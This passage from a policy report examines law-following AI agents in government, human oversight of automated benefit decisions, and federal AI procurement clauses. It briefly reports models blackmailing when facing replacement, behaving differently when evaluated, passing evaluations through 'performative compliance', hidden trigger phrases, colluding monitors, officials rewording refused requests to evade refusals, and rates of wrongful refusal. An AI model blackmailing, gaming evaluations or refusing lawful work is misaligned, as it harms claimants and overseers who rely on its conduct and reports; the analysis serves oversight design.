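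It also suggests that Congress could make official actions by an unapproved agent void. This would give outsiders a legal argument that OMB's memorandum M-25-21 denies them, but the rule could also harm the people it was meant to protect. If an office deployed an unapproved agent that refused 2,000 claims and granted 8,000, the grants would be void along with the refusals, unless Congress made an exception for people who relied on the grants.

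More speculative proposals include government agents that interact only with certified agents, and AI chips that run only certified agents. All of these proposals are preliminary and don't specify the passing score or who would run the test. An executive branch that wanted agents to obey unlawful orders should not be the one testing them.

### Does the software need legal duties?

The law currently imposes duties on people and organisations, so an AI agent cannot break it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. They argue that software able to read a law and adjust its conduct differs from an ordinary tool. If a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, they write, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

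Critics object that this treats software as a person and lets its makers escape blame. One critic, writing in Hyperdimensional, asks why anyone should treat a language model differently from cruise control, when users are responsible for many machines they do not understand. The article's answer is that developers and users would have their own duty to ensure that an agent follows the law. Laws that require intent are harder to apply to an agent. A court might infer intent from the agent's instructions and recorded reasoning, or ask only whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

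Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers legal actorship the most feasible part of the proposal. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, yet they have their own tax identity and assets, and a regulator must approve them before they operate. An AI agent could have a similar status, with fines paid from money set aside for that purpose. In government, however, these fines would mostly move public money from one account to another.

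Agencies could require AI agents to refuse unlawful orders without giving the agents legal status. A funding law could list certain crimes and prohibit an agent from doing anything that would be one of them if an official did it. This would be a product specification, enforceable against the agency and the vendor.

### Who decides what the law is?

Presidents have long had the final word on legal questions inside the executive branch, though they usually leave those questions to the Justice Department. An executive order of February 2025 says that the opinions of the president and the attorney general are "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, published that month, accepts that this rule is traditional in form. It objects that earlier presidents let somewhat detached lawyers vet their plans,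 whereas this administration was removing that check. It adds that most executive action is not subject to court review.

If an agent accepts every presidential interpretation of the law, the president can get it to carry out an illegal act by declaring the act lawful. An agent that relies on its own reading may reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it in thousands of cases. *Law-Following AI* considers a compromise in which the agent predicts what a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore improper influences on the outcome, such as bribed jurors, hidden evidence or a likely pardon. But prediction helps little with rules that no court will ever apply, including many that bind the executive.

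Following the courts also concentrates power in them. If one district judge could change how every government agent interprets a statute, a single mistake would immediately affect them all. The article suggests giving such disputes to three judges chosen at random from around the country.

A machine's refusal could also frustrate the voters who elected the president. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, sets out this argument to attack it. The Supreme Court has reasoned that the president should control the executive branch because only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. On that view, building software trained on the president's speeches and orders into every agency decision would be the purest form of democratic accountability. Rozenshtein calls this the absurd but logical conclusion of that reasoning, and argues that bureaucratic delay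 and expert dissent may be what protects the country from tyranny.

A simpler reply is that voters elect Congress too, so an agent that refuses to break a statute is carrying out the decision of an elected body. This reply works only when the statute is clear. When lawyers reasonably disagree about what the statute means, an agent that blocks the president is imposing one interpretation without having been elected to choose it.

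Law-following agents would also obey lawful orders more promptly than today's civil servants, some of whom delay instructions they dislike. A president would therefore gain power over lawful policy even if every agent refused to commit any crime. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the same design would help enforce repressive laws in a dictatorship.

Congress might lack the power to impose the requirement. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see good arguments that the requirement would not intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law, but they want those arguments to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

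### Wrong refusals

Unlawful orders are presumably rare, so even a careful agent could refuse many more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose agents in a large department receive 100,000 orders a year, of which 20 are plainly unlawful. Suppose also that they refuse 95% of the unlawful orders and 0.5% of the lawful ones. They would then make 19 correct refusals and about 500 wrong ones, so fewer than one refusal in 25 would be justified. For half the refusals to be right, the agents could refuse only about one lawful order in 5,000.

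Most of the 500 might delay an official by a few minutes, but in an emergency, one could lead to deaths. During a flood, an agent might refuse to give rescuers the addresses of disabled claimants because it missed an exception in the privacy law. The department could allow a refusal to be overridden if a second official, outside the first one's chain of command, approves, and keep a record. If the official who gave the order could override the refusal alone, the safeguard would be worthless. For routine work, approval could wait until morning, but a department that handles emergencies would need someone on duty at all hours.

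Forethought also worries about agents that refuse too much, and mentions a narrower rule that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order. This rule would cause fewer mistaken refusals than a general duty to follow the law. But it would not cover the AI warden, because abusing one prisoner does not threaten the constitutional order.

### Vendors and simulated compliance

The vendor trains the model, so its staff may make thousands of small choices about what counts as unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a company's ethics partly for this reason. They cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, as a case where a company's attempt to build in its values went wrong. Statutes have more legitimacy than a company's preferences, but someone still has to turn them into training examples and test answers.

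The Trump administration is wary of giving vendors this influence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that national security staff depend on. A vendor's built-in refusal would not necessarily breach that policy, because the memorandum also requires AI to operate in accordance with applicable law and defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective". A refusal that the government has tested and approved also differs from a vendor's power to disable a system during a war. The memorandum does not say whether a system should refuse an unlawful order, and instead makes commanders and agency heads accountable. The US privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's references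 to constitutional rights as lip service.

Congress could reduce vendors' discretion by publishing the list of laws and having judges or independent lawyers write the test cases. It would also have to stop agencies from retraining a model to remove its refusals. Rozenshtein notes that the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email, and that Meta could not refuse because anyone can run the model. An approval should therefore apply only to the exact version an agency runs, and lapse if anyone retrains it.

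Hernandez Delgado doubts that a passing score would show much. An agent might display "performative compliance", obeying the law during an evaluation and breaking it once oversight weakens. The paper describes Anthropic experiments that placed 16 models in simulated companies. Every major model did something harmful, such as blackmail, when it faced replacement or when its goals conflicted with its operator's. Explicit instructions against such behavior only partly helped. In another study, five of 25 models responded to harmful requests at measurably different rates depending on whether they appeared to be under evaluation or in use. All these models are now old, but evaluation awareness makes good scores from newer models less informative too.

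In one encouraging test, researchers gave eight models 322 requests to help break the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90% of them, and the best refused over 98%. But the requests were blatant, and an official can reword a refused request. If each new wording has an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts give the official about a 64% chance of at least one success. An office should therefore lock the request after the first refusal so that the official cannot try again.

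Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent can also follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Teaching it to respect the purpose requires the kind of moral judgment that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by choosing law over values. Hernandez Delgado's paper proposes a benchmark that would measure correct refusals, the quality of the legal reasons given, wrongful refusals of lawful requests, and whether the agent keeps refusing unlawful requests over a long conversation. It also proposes repeating the test after every significant update and monitoring the agent in use. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that no secret phrase would switch off the safeguard, which is part of the general problem of testing for hidden aims.

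These doubts weaken the claim that a certificate could guarantee lawful conduct, but they are not a reason to prefer an agent with no legal limits, which would obey the criminal order without any need for deception.

### Three orders to a benefits agent

An AI agent that doubts that an order is lawful can refuse it, pause to ask a lawyer, or report it to an inspector. The best response depends on how clear the law is and whether the office could undo the harm.

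| Order | Refuse | Pause and ask a lawyer | Report to an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent medical letters so that the office can stop paying three journalists | Blocks this attempt | Adds only delay, since no lawyer could make it legal | Warns others that the official may try again |
| Reject a class of claims under a new and disputed presidential reading of the statute | Puts the model's reading above the president's | Produces a legal opinion with a name on it | Tells an outsider about the dispute |
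| Recover every overpayment from the past ten years at once, as the statute allows | Blocks a lawful policy | Confirms that the order is lawful | Gives the inspector no breach to investigate |

O'Keefe and colleagues designed their proposal for cases like the forged letters, where the agent should refuse the order. It should also report the order, because the official could give the same job to a person or to a model that would comply.

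For the disputed order, a pause is better. The agent could set out the conflicting authorities and ask a government lawyer for a written opinion. The weakness is that the lawyer works for the same government that gave the order. Executive Functions reports that the administration dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025, and that the defence secretary did not want lawyers acting as "roadblocks". A court or a later investigation could still examine the signed opinion. If the lawyer approves, the benefits agent should probably comply, because the office can repay the claimants if it loses in court. If a court is considering a deportation case, the agent arranging the deportation should wait for the ruling, because a later one may come too late to help.

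A duty to follow the law does not prevent the harm from the third order. Rozenshtein warns that legislators set harsh penalties assuming that officials would overlook minor breaches. Agents could enforce every rule against everyone, which would be harsher than the legislature intended. The agent could tell the official how many people would fall into debt and suggest instalments if the statute permits them. It should then obey. If the policy is cruel, the legislature should change the statute, and a vendor's model should not decide which lawful policies are too harsh to carry out.

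Reporting would work best if the software automatically sent every refusal to a fixed recipient. The agent would then not have to choose whom to contact or what to disclose, and would be less likely to send a confidential file to the wrong place. But the department in the earlier example would produce about 519 reports a year, nearly all mistaken, so the inspector would need staff to sort them. Inspectors can also be removed, and the administration had dismissed several by February 2025. Rozenshtein notes that even an independent inspector for AI might come under the influence of the agencies it oversees.

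### Proposals against AI-assisted seizures of power

A model that judges each order separately could still help someone seize power. An organiser might ask one agent which army units are on leave, another for judges' home addresses, and a third to draft an emergency decree. Each request could have an innocent explanation. Forethought proposes several safeguards that do not rely on one agent's judgment:

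- limits on how much autonomous force any one person can command;
- a requirement that several people authorise its use;
- geofencing, which prevents a system from operating outside a set area;
- comprehensive logs of government AI use, kept as federal records;
- automatic alerts to a court or a congressional committee about suspicious AI behaviour;
- protection for national security staff who report abuses to Congress;
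- more capacity for GAO to inspect AI in national security.

An overseer with access to the logs and alerts has the best chance of connecting the three requests, because it can see all of them. Forethought observes that AI systems can be easier to audit than people, since they create records that other AI systems can search. Vendors are badly placed to connect the requests, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. But the monitoring system would also be a powerful surveillance tool, and it could be misused to identify officials who resist. Its alerts should therefore go directly to a body that the president cannot dismiss or instruct.

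Requiring several people to authorise force would slow the response to a surprise attack, and would give little protection if one leader appointed them all. At least one should come from outside that leader's chain of command. Forethought also wants plans ready in case the government runs its own frontier AI project. Under these plans, several institutions would share control, outsiders would audit the project, and its powers would expire unless renewed. A government would probably design such a project during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists.

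## Human review, notice and appeal

Most wrong decisions in a benefits office are mistakes made while trying to follow the law, not the result of unlawful orders. The model misreads a pension statement, or the software contains a mistaken rule. Governments usually rely on officials who check the system or claimants who complain to correct such errors. Legislators often call all of this "human oversight", a term that covers four different protections.

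### Four protections

In the benefits office they would look like this:

- A human decides. An official reads the claim and chooses the outcome, and the model only advises.
- A human can intervene. The model decides, and an official may stop it or change the result.
- Notice. The office tells the claimant that AI contributed to the decision.
- A fresh human decision. After a refusal, an official who had no part in it decides the claim again from the evidence.

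An office can offer any of these without the others. For instance, a supervisor may have the power to reverse Model B's refusals but look only at monthly totals, so nobody reads the individual case files.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches for exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. All three terms describe the official's job, so a claimant could have no right to notice or an appeal under any of them.

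### What New York and Britain enacted

New York's law began as a 2023 State Senate bill, the *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act*, or LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. Britain rewrote its rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rules have applied since 5 February 2026.

| Protection | New York's act as signed in 2024 | Britain since February 2026 |
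|---|---|---|
| A human decides | No | Only for some decisions that use sensitive data |
| A human can intervene | Yes: trained reviewers who can approve, deny or modify any decision | Yes, if the person asks and the decision was solely automated |
| Notice | Only a published description of the agency's method of notice, "if any" | Yes, if the decision was solely automated |
| A fresh human decision | No | A right to contest a solely automated decision, with no stated standard for the second look |

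New York has twice enacted a human-review rule and repealed it before it bound any agency, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. The first version was due to take effect in December 2025, but in February 2025 Governor Hochul signed an amendment that removed it along with the impact assessments, as the newsletter Byte Back reported. In the memorandum for that amendment, the sponsor called some of the provisions unnecessarily burdensome. A second law partly restored both requirements in December 2025, and another amendment repealed them two months later.

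The protections for public employees survived. Agencies may not use AI to displace workers or take over duties that employees now perform. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the law, objects that this rules out most of the productivity gains AI could bring. The rule may also keep humans deciding benefit claims where they do so today, but it exists to protect jobs. A union can invoke it when an agency automates a clerk's work, though it does not help a claimant whom the software has misjudged.

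In Britain, a person subject to a "solely automated" decision with a legal or similarly significant effect can get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. None of these four safeguards applies if an official was meaningfully involved, so an office has a reason to describe its reviewers' role as meaningful even when they change very little.

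The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has tried to prevent this. It asks whether a human can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has "the authority, discretion and competence to alter it", so approving decisions without scrutiny fails the test. But the ICO's impact assessment of its draft guidance (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether a given arrangement counts as meaningful involvement.

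A disability claim gets more protection because it contains health data. An office may not decide such a claim by software alone unless either the claimant explicitly consents, or the law requires or authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest. The police may withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is weaker still. A decision counts as entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision would apparently not count if an official could have intervened but never did.

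Before the 2025 act, British law prohibited most solely automated decisions and listed exceptions. The ICO describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy (2026). The European Union still has the older restriction, in Article 22 of its data protection regulation. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links that restriction to a fine of €825 million against Uber. The EU's AI Act will also require public bodies to tell people when a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, but this duty has been delayed to December 2027.

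### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits affair

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits only in the second half, when he earned nothing. Robodebt would spread his income over all 26 fortnights, so he would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which he had truthfully reported zero. The department would then ask him to prove that he had not been overpaid.

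Australia's Robodebt scheme raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*. Heavy public criticism began by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and an A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020, The New Daily (2023) reports. In July 2023 the commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

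Robodebt raised debts without a human deciding each case. Under the earlier process, staff investigated a mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips before raising a debt. Robodebt removed most of that work to save money. Claimants could still appeal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. But each decision cancelled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method on everyone else.

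Michigan's unemployment agency launched its fraud system, MiDAS, in October 2013. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud and demand the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The questionnaires often went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. Some first heard of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refund.

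The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. It found that about 85% of some 40,000 findings made by the software alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong too. The two groups contained different cases, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped, but many errors clearly remained even when staff were involved. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

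MiDAS claimants had a right to appeal, but they lacked basic notice that they were accused, of what, and on what evidence. The deadline to appeal could therefore pass before they knew there was anything to appeal.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials examined the files, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that they received no explanation when the tax authority's risk-scoring model gave an application a high score. The authority treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's allowance. The government at first estimated that it had wronged about 26,000 parents. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million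 for processing applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

Dutch parents could appeal too, but for years judges accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019. Before then, appeals gave parents no real reconsideration because judges applied the same harsh rule as the original demand. More human involvement of the same kind would probably have changed little. The committee criticised the judges as well as the officials and the legislature.

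Two of these systems used very little technology. Robodebt divided a number by 26, and MiDAS relied heavily on fixed rules, including a similar way of spreading wages over a quarter. A law that applies only to AI could fail to cover both, and OMB's memorandum M-25-21 would not cover Robodebt. New York's 2024 act included software that applies "predefined rules", but the amendment introduced to replace most of it (New York State Senate, 2025) created a public inventory of AI systems that leaves out rule-based ones. British law avoids this problem because it regulates decisions, and the ICO explains that a system need not involve AI or complex algorithms to be covered.

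### Do human reviewers catch errors?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that a nominal overseer can make a flawed system look acceptable and take the blame when it fails. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision, and then to produce evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then review both. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends that officials consider whether to use AI at all before they consider how.

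Reviewers can trust an algorithm too much or too little, and training that corrects one error may worsen the other. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes automation bias, in which people defer to an algorithm and miss errors they had the information to detect, and algorithm aversion, in which they discount its forecasts after seeing it fail, even if those forecasts are still better than the human alternative.

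Some of Green's evidence comes from experiments with Yiling Chen. In 2019 they gave participants the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, some with a risk score and some without. Participants who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and in some conditions seeing it widened the racial disparity in their judgments. Expertise only partly protects people from such errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

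*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more hopeful result from a real child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania. For a period, a technical fault caused the county's software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view. A British social worker described in *Fault Lines* (2026) could also do this, and noticed that an AI summary had got an assessment completely wrong, which an official who saw only the summary could not have done.

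People also make mistakes when they decide without AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that they tend to release high-risk defendants whose current charge is minor and to treat low-risk defendants harshly when the charge is serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it was more consistent.

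Working conditions can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI recommendation. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), one civil-society participant raised this concern about Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers. The public register describes the caseworker as having the final say. But a caseworker who departs from the recommendation may have to write a justification, even when short of time, and quality-assurance staff then check it. Accepting the recommendation requires no extra work. Nobody had measured how this affects decisions. An office could reduce this imbalance with little effort by checking a random sample of agreements as strictly as it checks disagreements.

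When a system sends only selected outputs to people for review, even a perfect reviewer can correct only those outputs. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory experiment with one model and one labelling task, makes this point but did not observe what reviewers did with the outputs they received. Research on AI agents has the same gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of this work is either theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks. There is still little evidence from officials doing their ordinary jobs.

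### The cost of reviewing 58,500 flags

The fraud detector in the earlier example produces 58,500 flags from a million claims, and about 85% of those flags are on claims from honest people. Reviewing every flag for 20 minutes would take 19,500 hours, or about eleven full-time reviewers for a year. At $60 an hour, the reviews would cost roughly $1.2 million, or just over a dollar per claim. Full investigations would take far more staff, but a first check of each flagged file is affordable.

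Suppose the reviewers recognise 80% of the false flags and wrongly clear 10% of the true ones. They will stop 8,100 fraudulent claims and 9,900 honest ones. That is far fewer honest claims than the 49,500 that the detector flagged, but the office still cuts off more honest people than fraudsters. If a manager cuts the review time to two minutes a case, one or two reviewers can do the job, and the office can still report that a human reviewed every case. In either case, the reviewers won't find the 1,000 frauds that the detector missed, because they never see those files.

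The office could test its reviewers by giving them old claims that it knows to be honest, each with a false flag, mixed in with their usual files. Adding 1,170 such claims would take 390 extra hours of work. The share that reviewers wrongly stopped would show whether their involvement was meaningful. A rule could require this test and set a minimum score, which would be easier to enforce than a requirement that reviewers "understand" the system.

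### When agents act too fast

An AI agent that takes 50 steps on each of a million claims a year performs 50 million acts. Reviewing each act for 20 minutes would take more than 9,000 full-time staff. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 80, but would leave them time to do little more than click "approve". Human review of every act is therefore impractical, and an official who approves only the final result may never see the step where the agent went wrong.

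In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that people make their judgments in advance. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would register each agent and tie it to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. That party would approve machine-readable limits, and separate software would check each governed act against them before it took effect. The software could allow the act, deny it, forward it or escalate it, and only an escalation would take up a person's time. In the benefits office, the limits might let the agent request records and pay undisputed claims, but require it to escalate every refusal.

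Blycha and colleagues compare the arrangement to a manager delegating defined powers to a large workforce. They accept that the person reviewing escalations may tire and start approving them by reflex, so AULA would cap the rate of escalations. If too many came in, it would narrow the agent's powers or require a second approver. Every approval would name the person who gave it and permit only the specific act described, and the agent could not suppress an escalation. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that these rules cannot ensure the person thinks carefully, and they list testing in practice as an open question.

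Preset limits can prevent an agent from exceeding its authority, but they also enforce any mistaken rule written into them. If officials had written income averaging into AULA's limits, the software would have approved every Robodebt notice. The proposal also includes a component that learns from the official's past decisions and suggests that the agent stop escalating acts the official consistently approves. If the official approved those acts without thinking, the new rule would be based on inattention, though a person would have to authorise the change.

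British law would probably still treat an agent's refusals within such limits as solely automated. According to Inside Privacy, designing a system beforehand does not count as meaningful involvement in its decisions under the ICO's draft guidance. Claimants would then keep their right to challenge the refusals. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that the regulator also holds organisations responsible for personal data when AI acts autonomously. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that it asked for evidence on agents by that date, including on how to log what they do. The answers will inform a statutory code.

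Another answer is to have AI monitor the agents. An AI monitor is fast enough, but Blycha and colleagues point out that it has the same weaknesses as the system it monitors, and that two copies of one model may collude. A third answer is to sort actions by the harm they could do. Singapore's voluntary framework for agents includes case studies that rank actions by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight is, and that bar the agent from actions in the highest tier.

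*AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, has a simpler rule. The system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. Suppose the benefits agent approves 800,000 claims and queues the other 200,000. At 20 minutes each, the queue would need about 38 reviewers. The office would pay some people who were not entitled, and it would need a deadline for reviews, because leaving a claim in the queue for a year is effectively a refusal. For decisions about income, this seems better than trying to supervise every step, because approvals are fast and people spend their time where a mistake does the most damage.

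### Who is able to appeal

Appeals help only people who know about them and can find the time, gather the evidence and perhaps pay for a lawyer. This limits how far they can make up for weak review at the first stage, which officials sometimes defend by pointing to the right to appeal. Suppose one in ten of the 9,900 honest claimants whose payments the office stopped appeals, and nine in ten of those appeals succeed. The office then corrects 891 mistakes and leaves about 9,000 uncorrected. The people who do not appeal probably include many who are ill, have little money or cannot read the language of the letter.

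M-25-21 requires agencies to offer appeals when appropriate but does not require them to disclose that AI was involved. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of American AI policies, points out that people need to be able to name a system to complain about it. Public inventories help a little. Maryland lists 75 uses and Connecticut lists 31 systems, but a claimant would have to find the list and guess which entry had affected the claim. The New York State AFL-CIO (2025), supporting an expansion of the LOADinG Act, argued that agencies often use such tools without the public's knowledge.

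LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's public bodies, warns that the duty to explain an automated decision's logic and consequences may deter some of them from using the new British freedoms. People will also stop reading the notice if every letter contains the same sentence about software. A useful notice would state which facts led to the refusal, which of them came from a model, what evidence would change the result and how to reach a person. An office that cannot provide the first two probably should not use the system to refuse claims.

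*Between Niti and Nyaya* recommends turning agencies' duties into rights that affected people can enforce where the harm is serious enough. That would help claimants who sue, but most will not. The office can protect the others by continuing payments until an appeal ends, and by treating successful appeals as evidence about the system. If nine in ten appeals against fraud flags succeed, the office should suspend the detector and reopen the cases of people who never complained. Because people who appeal are not representative, it should also reconsider a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Australia's tribunals upheld appeals for years, but no rule obliged the department to act on that warning.

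## Contract terms on neutrality, disclosure and performance

A benefits office needs the vendor's help to tell a claimant which facts in a refusal came from an AI model, or to find out whether an update made the model worse. M-25-21 binds only the agency, but the purchase contract also binds the vendor. Since October 2026, new contracts for language models through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, have had to include a standard clause on data, disclosure, accuracy and bias.

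### How a clause binds, and whom it misses

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, and the clause became mandatory on 19 October without a vote in Congress. GSA had planned to move even faster, taking comments for two weeks and then modifying the contracts on its multiple award schedule, a catalogue from which agencies order on terms already agreed. Companies would have had 60 days to accept, according to the law firm WSGR. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also required vendors to carry out, as far as possible, any OMB directive on AI issued during the contract, so companies would have been agreeing to rules not yet written.

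A company can refuse the clause but risks losing the customer. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that GSA intends the clause for its government-wide contracts, so the same text applies to the suppliers of many agencies. The clause also overrides the vendor's terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking.

The clause leaves large gaps, however. It does not cover a system that an agency builds itself or a free model that its staff download. It gives a claimant no rights, since the claimant is not a party to the contract. The March draft covered AI systems of every kind, but the later versions cover only large language models (LLMs) and products built on them, so they exclude a fraud detector that uses ordinary statistics. They also exclude AI that a contractor uses internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A consultant who used a chatbot to draft a report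 and delivered it with invented citations, as Deloitte did in Australia, would probably not have broken this clause.

### From the "woke AI" order to a contract term

In April 2025, OMB issued M-25-22, its memorandum on buying AI, together with M-25-21. M-25-22 requires contract terms that stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent and that make it easier to change suppliers. It favours AI developed and produced in the United States. For high-impact uses, the contract must let the agency carry out the minimum practices, so that it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's voluntary cooperation. The memorandum also directs agencies to give vendors "clear and specific requirements". Contractors later quoted that phrase against GSA.

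In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

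To explain the administration's reasons, the order cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes and the American founders in its pictures, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other groups. The order accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but argues that it must not buy ones that sacrifice truth to an agenda. The distinction is reasonable in principle, because an official who relies on a model's summary of history or science has an interest in its accuracy, whichever way it errs.

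In December 2025, OMB turned the order into purchasing instructions in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their procurement policies and were to put the principles into their LLM contracts. Vendors would show compliance mainly by providing an acceptable use policy, a model or system card describing the product, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency could ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. OMB set no neutrality score, so at this stage vendors mostly had to disclose information.

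### The March and June drafts

GSA's first draft would have required much more than disclosure, and the agency published a second on 17 June after heavy criticism from industry. The table draws on the March text and two law firms' comparisons, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026).

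| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign components | American AI only; no part that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled | Use US-controlled models as far as possible; incidental foreign parts allowed if they create no security or control risk |
| Licence | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Limited to the purposes and work in the contract |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it; DEI named as a dogma | A duty to ensure it, without that qualifier; DEI not named |
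| Disclosure | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award; test methods and known biases on request | All LLMs used or made available, normally within 120 days of starting work; no duty to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| Suppliers | The main contractor answers for every "service provider" | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier |
| Termination for bias | Contractor pays reasonable removal costs, with no cap | Written notice and a chance to fix the fault first; the contracting officer sets a cap |

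The March licence let the government use the AI system for any lawful purpose. It appeared shortly after the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in a dispute over a similar demand from the Pentagon, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. It also barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require the vendor to retrain the model. A vendor might therefore have had to switch off a filter that blocked certain requests, but could have left in place a refusal the model learned in training. GSA removed both the any-lawful-use term and the ban on refusals in June.

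According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft was stricter only on neutrality. It dropped the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor could no longer defend itself by pointing to what the model's developer was willing to do. It also listed ways to build a slant into a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

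Suppose the benefits office buys a tool that summarises medical files, with a different company in each of the four supplier roles. One company trained the underlying model (the developer), a cloud company runs it (the operator), a consultancy wrote its instructions and connected it to the files (the integrator), and a small firm sells the finished product (the service provider). Under the March terms, whichever company signed the contract was responsible for all the others. The June terms gave each role its own list of duties and required the signatory to pass each company the list for its role.

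### What GSA adopted

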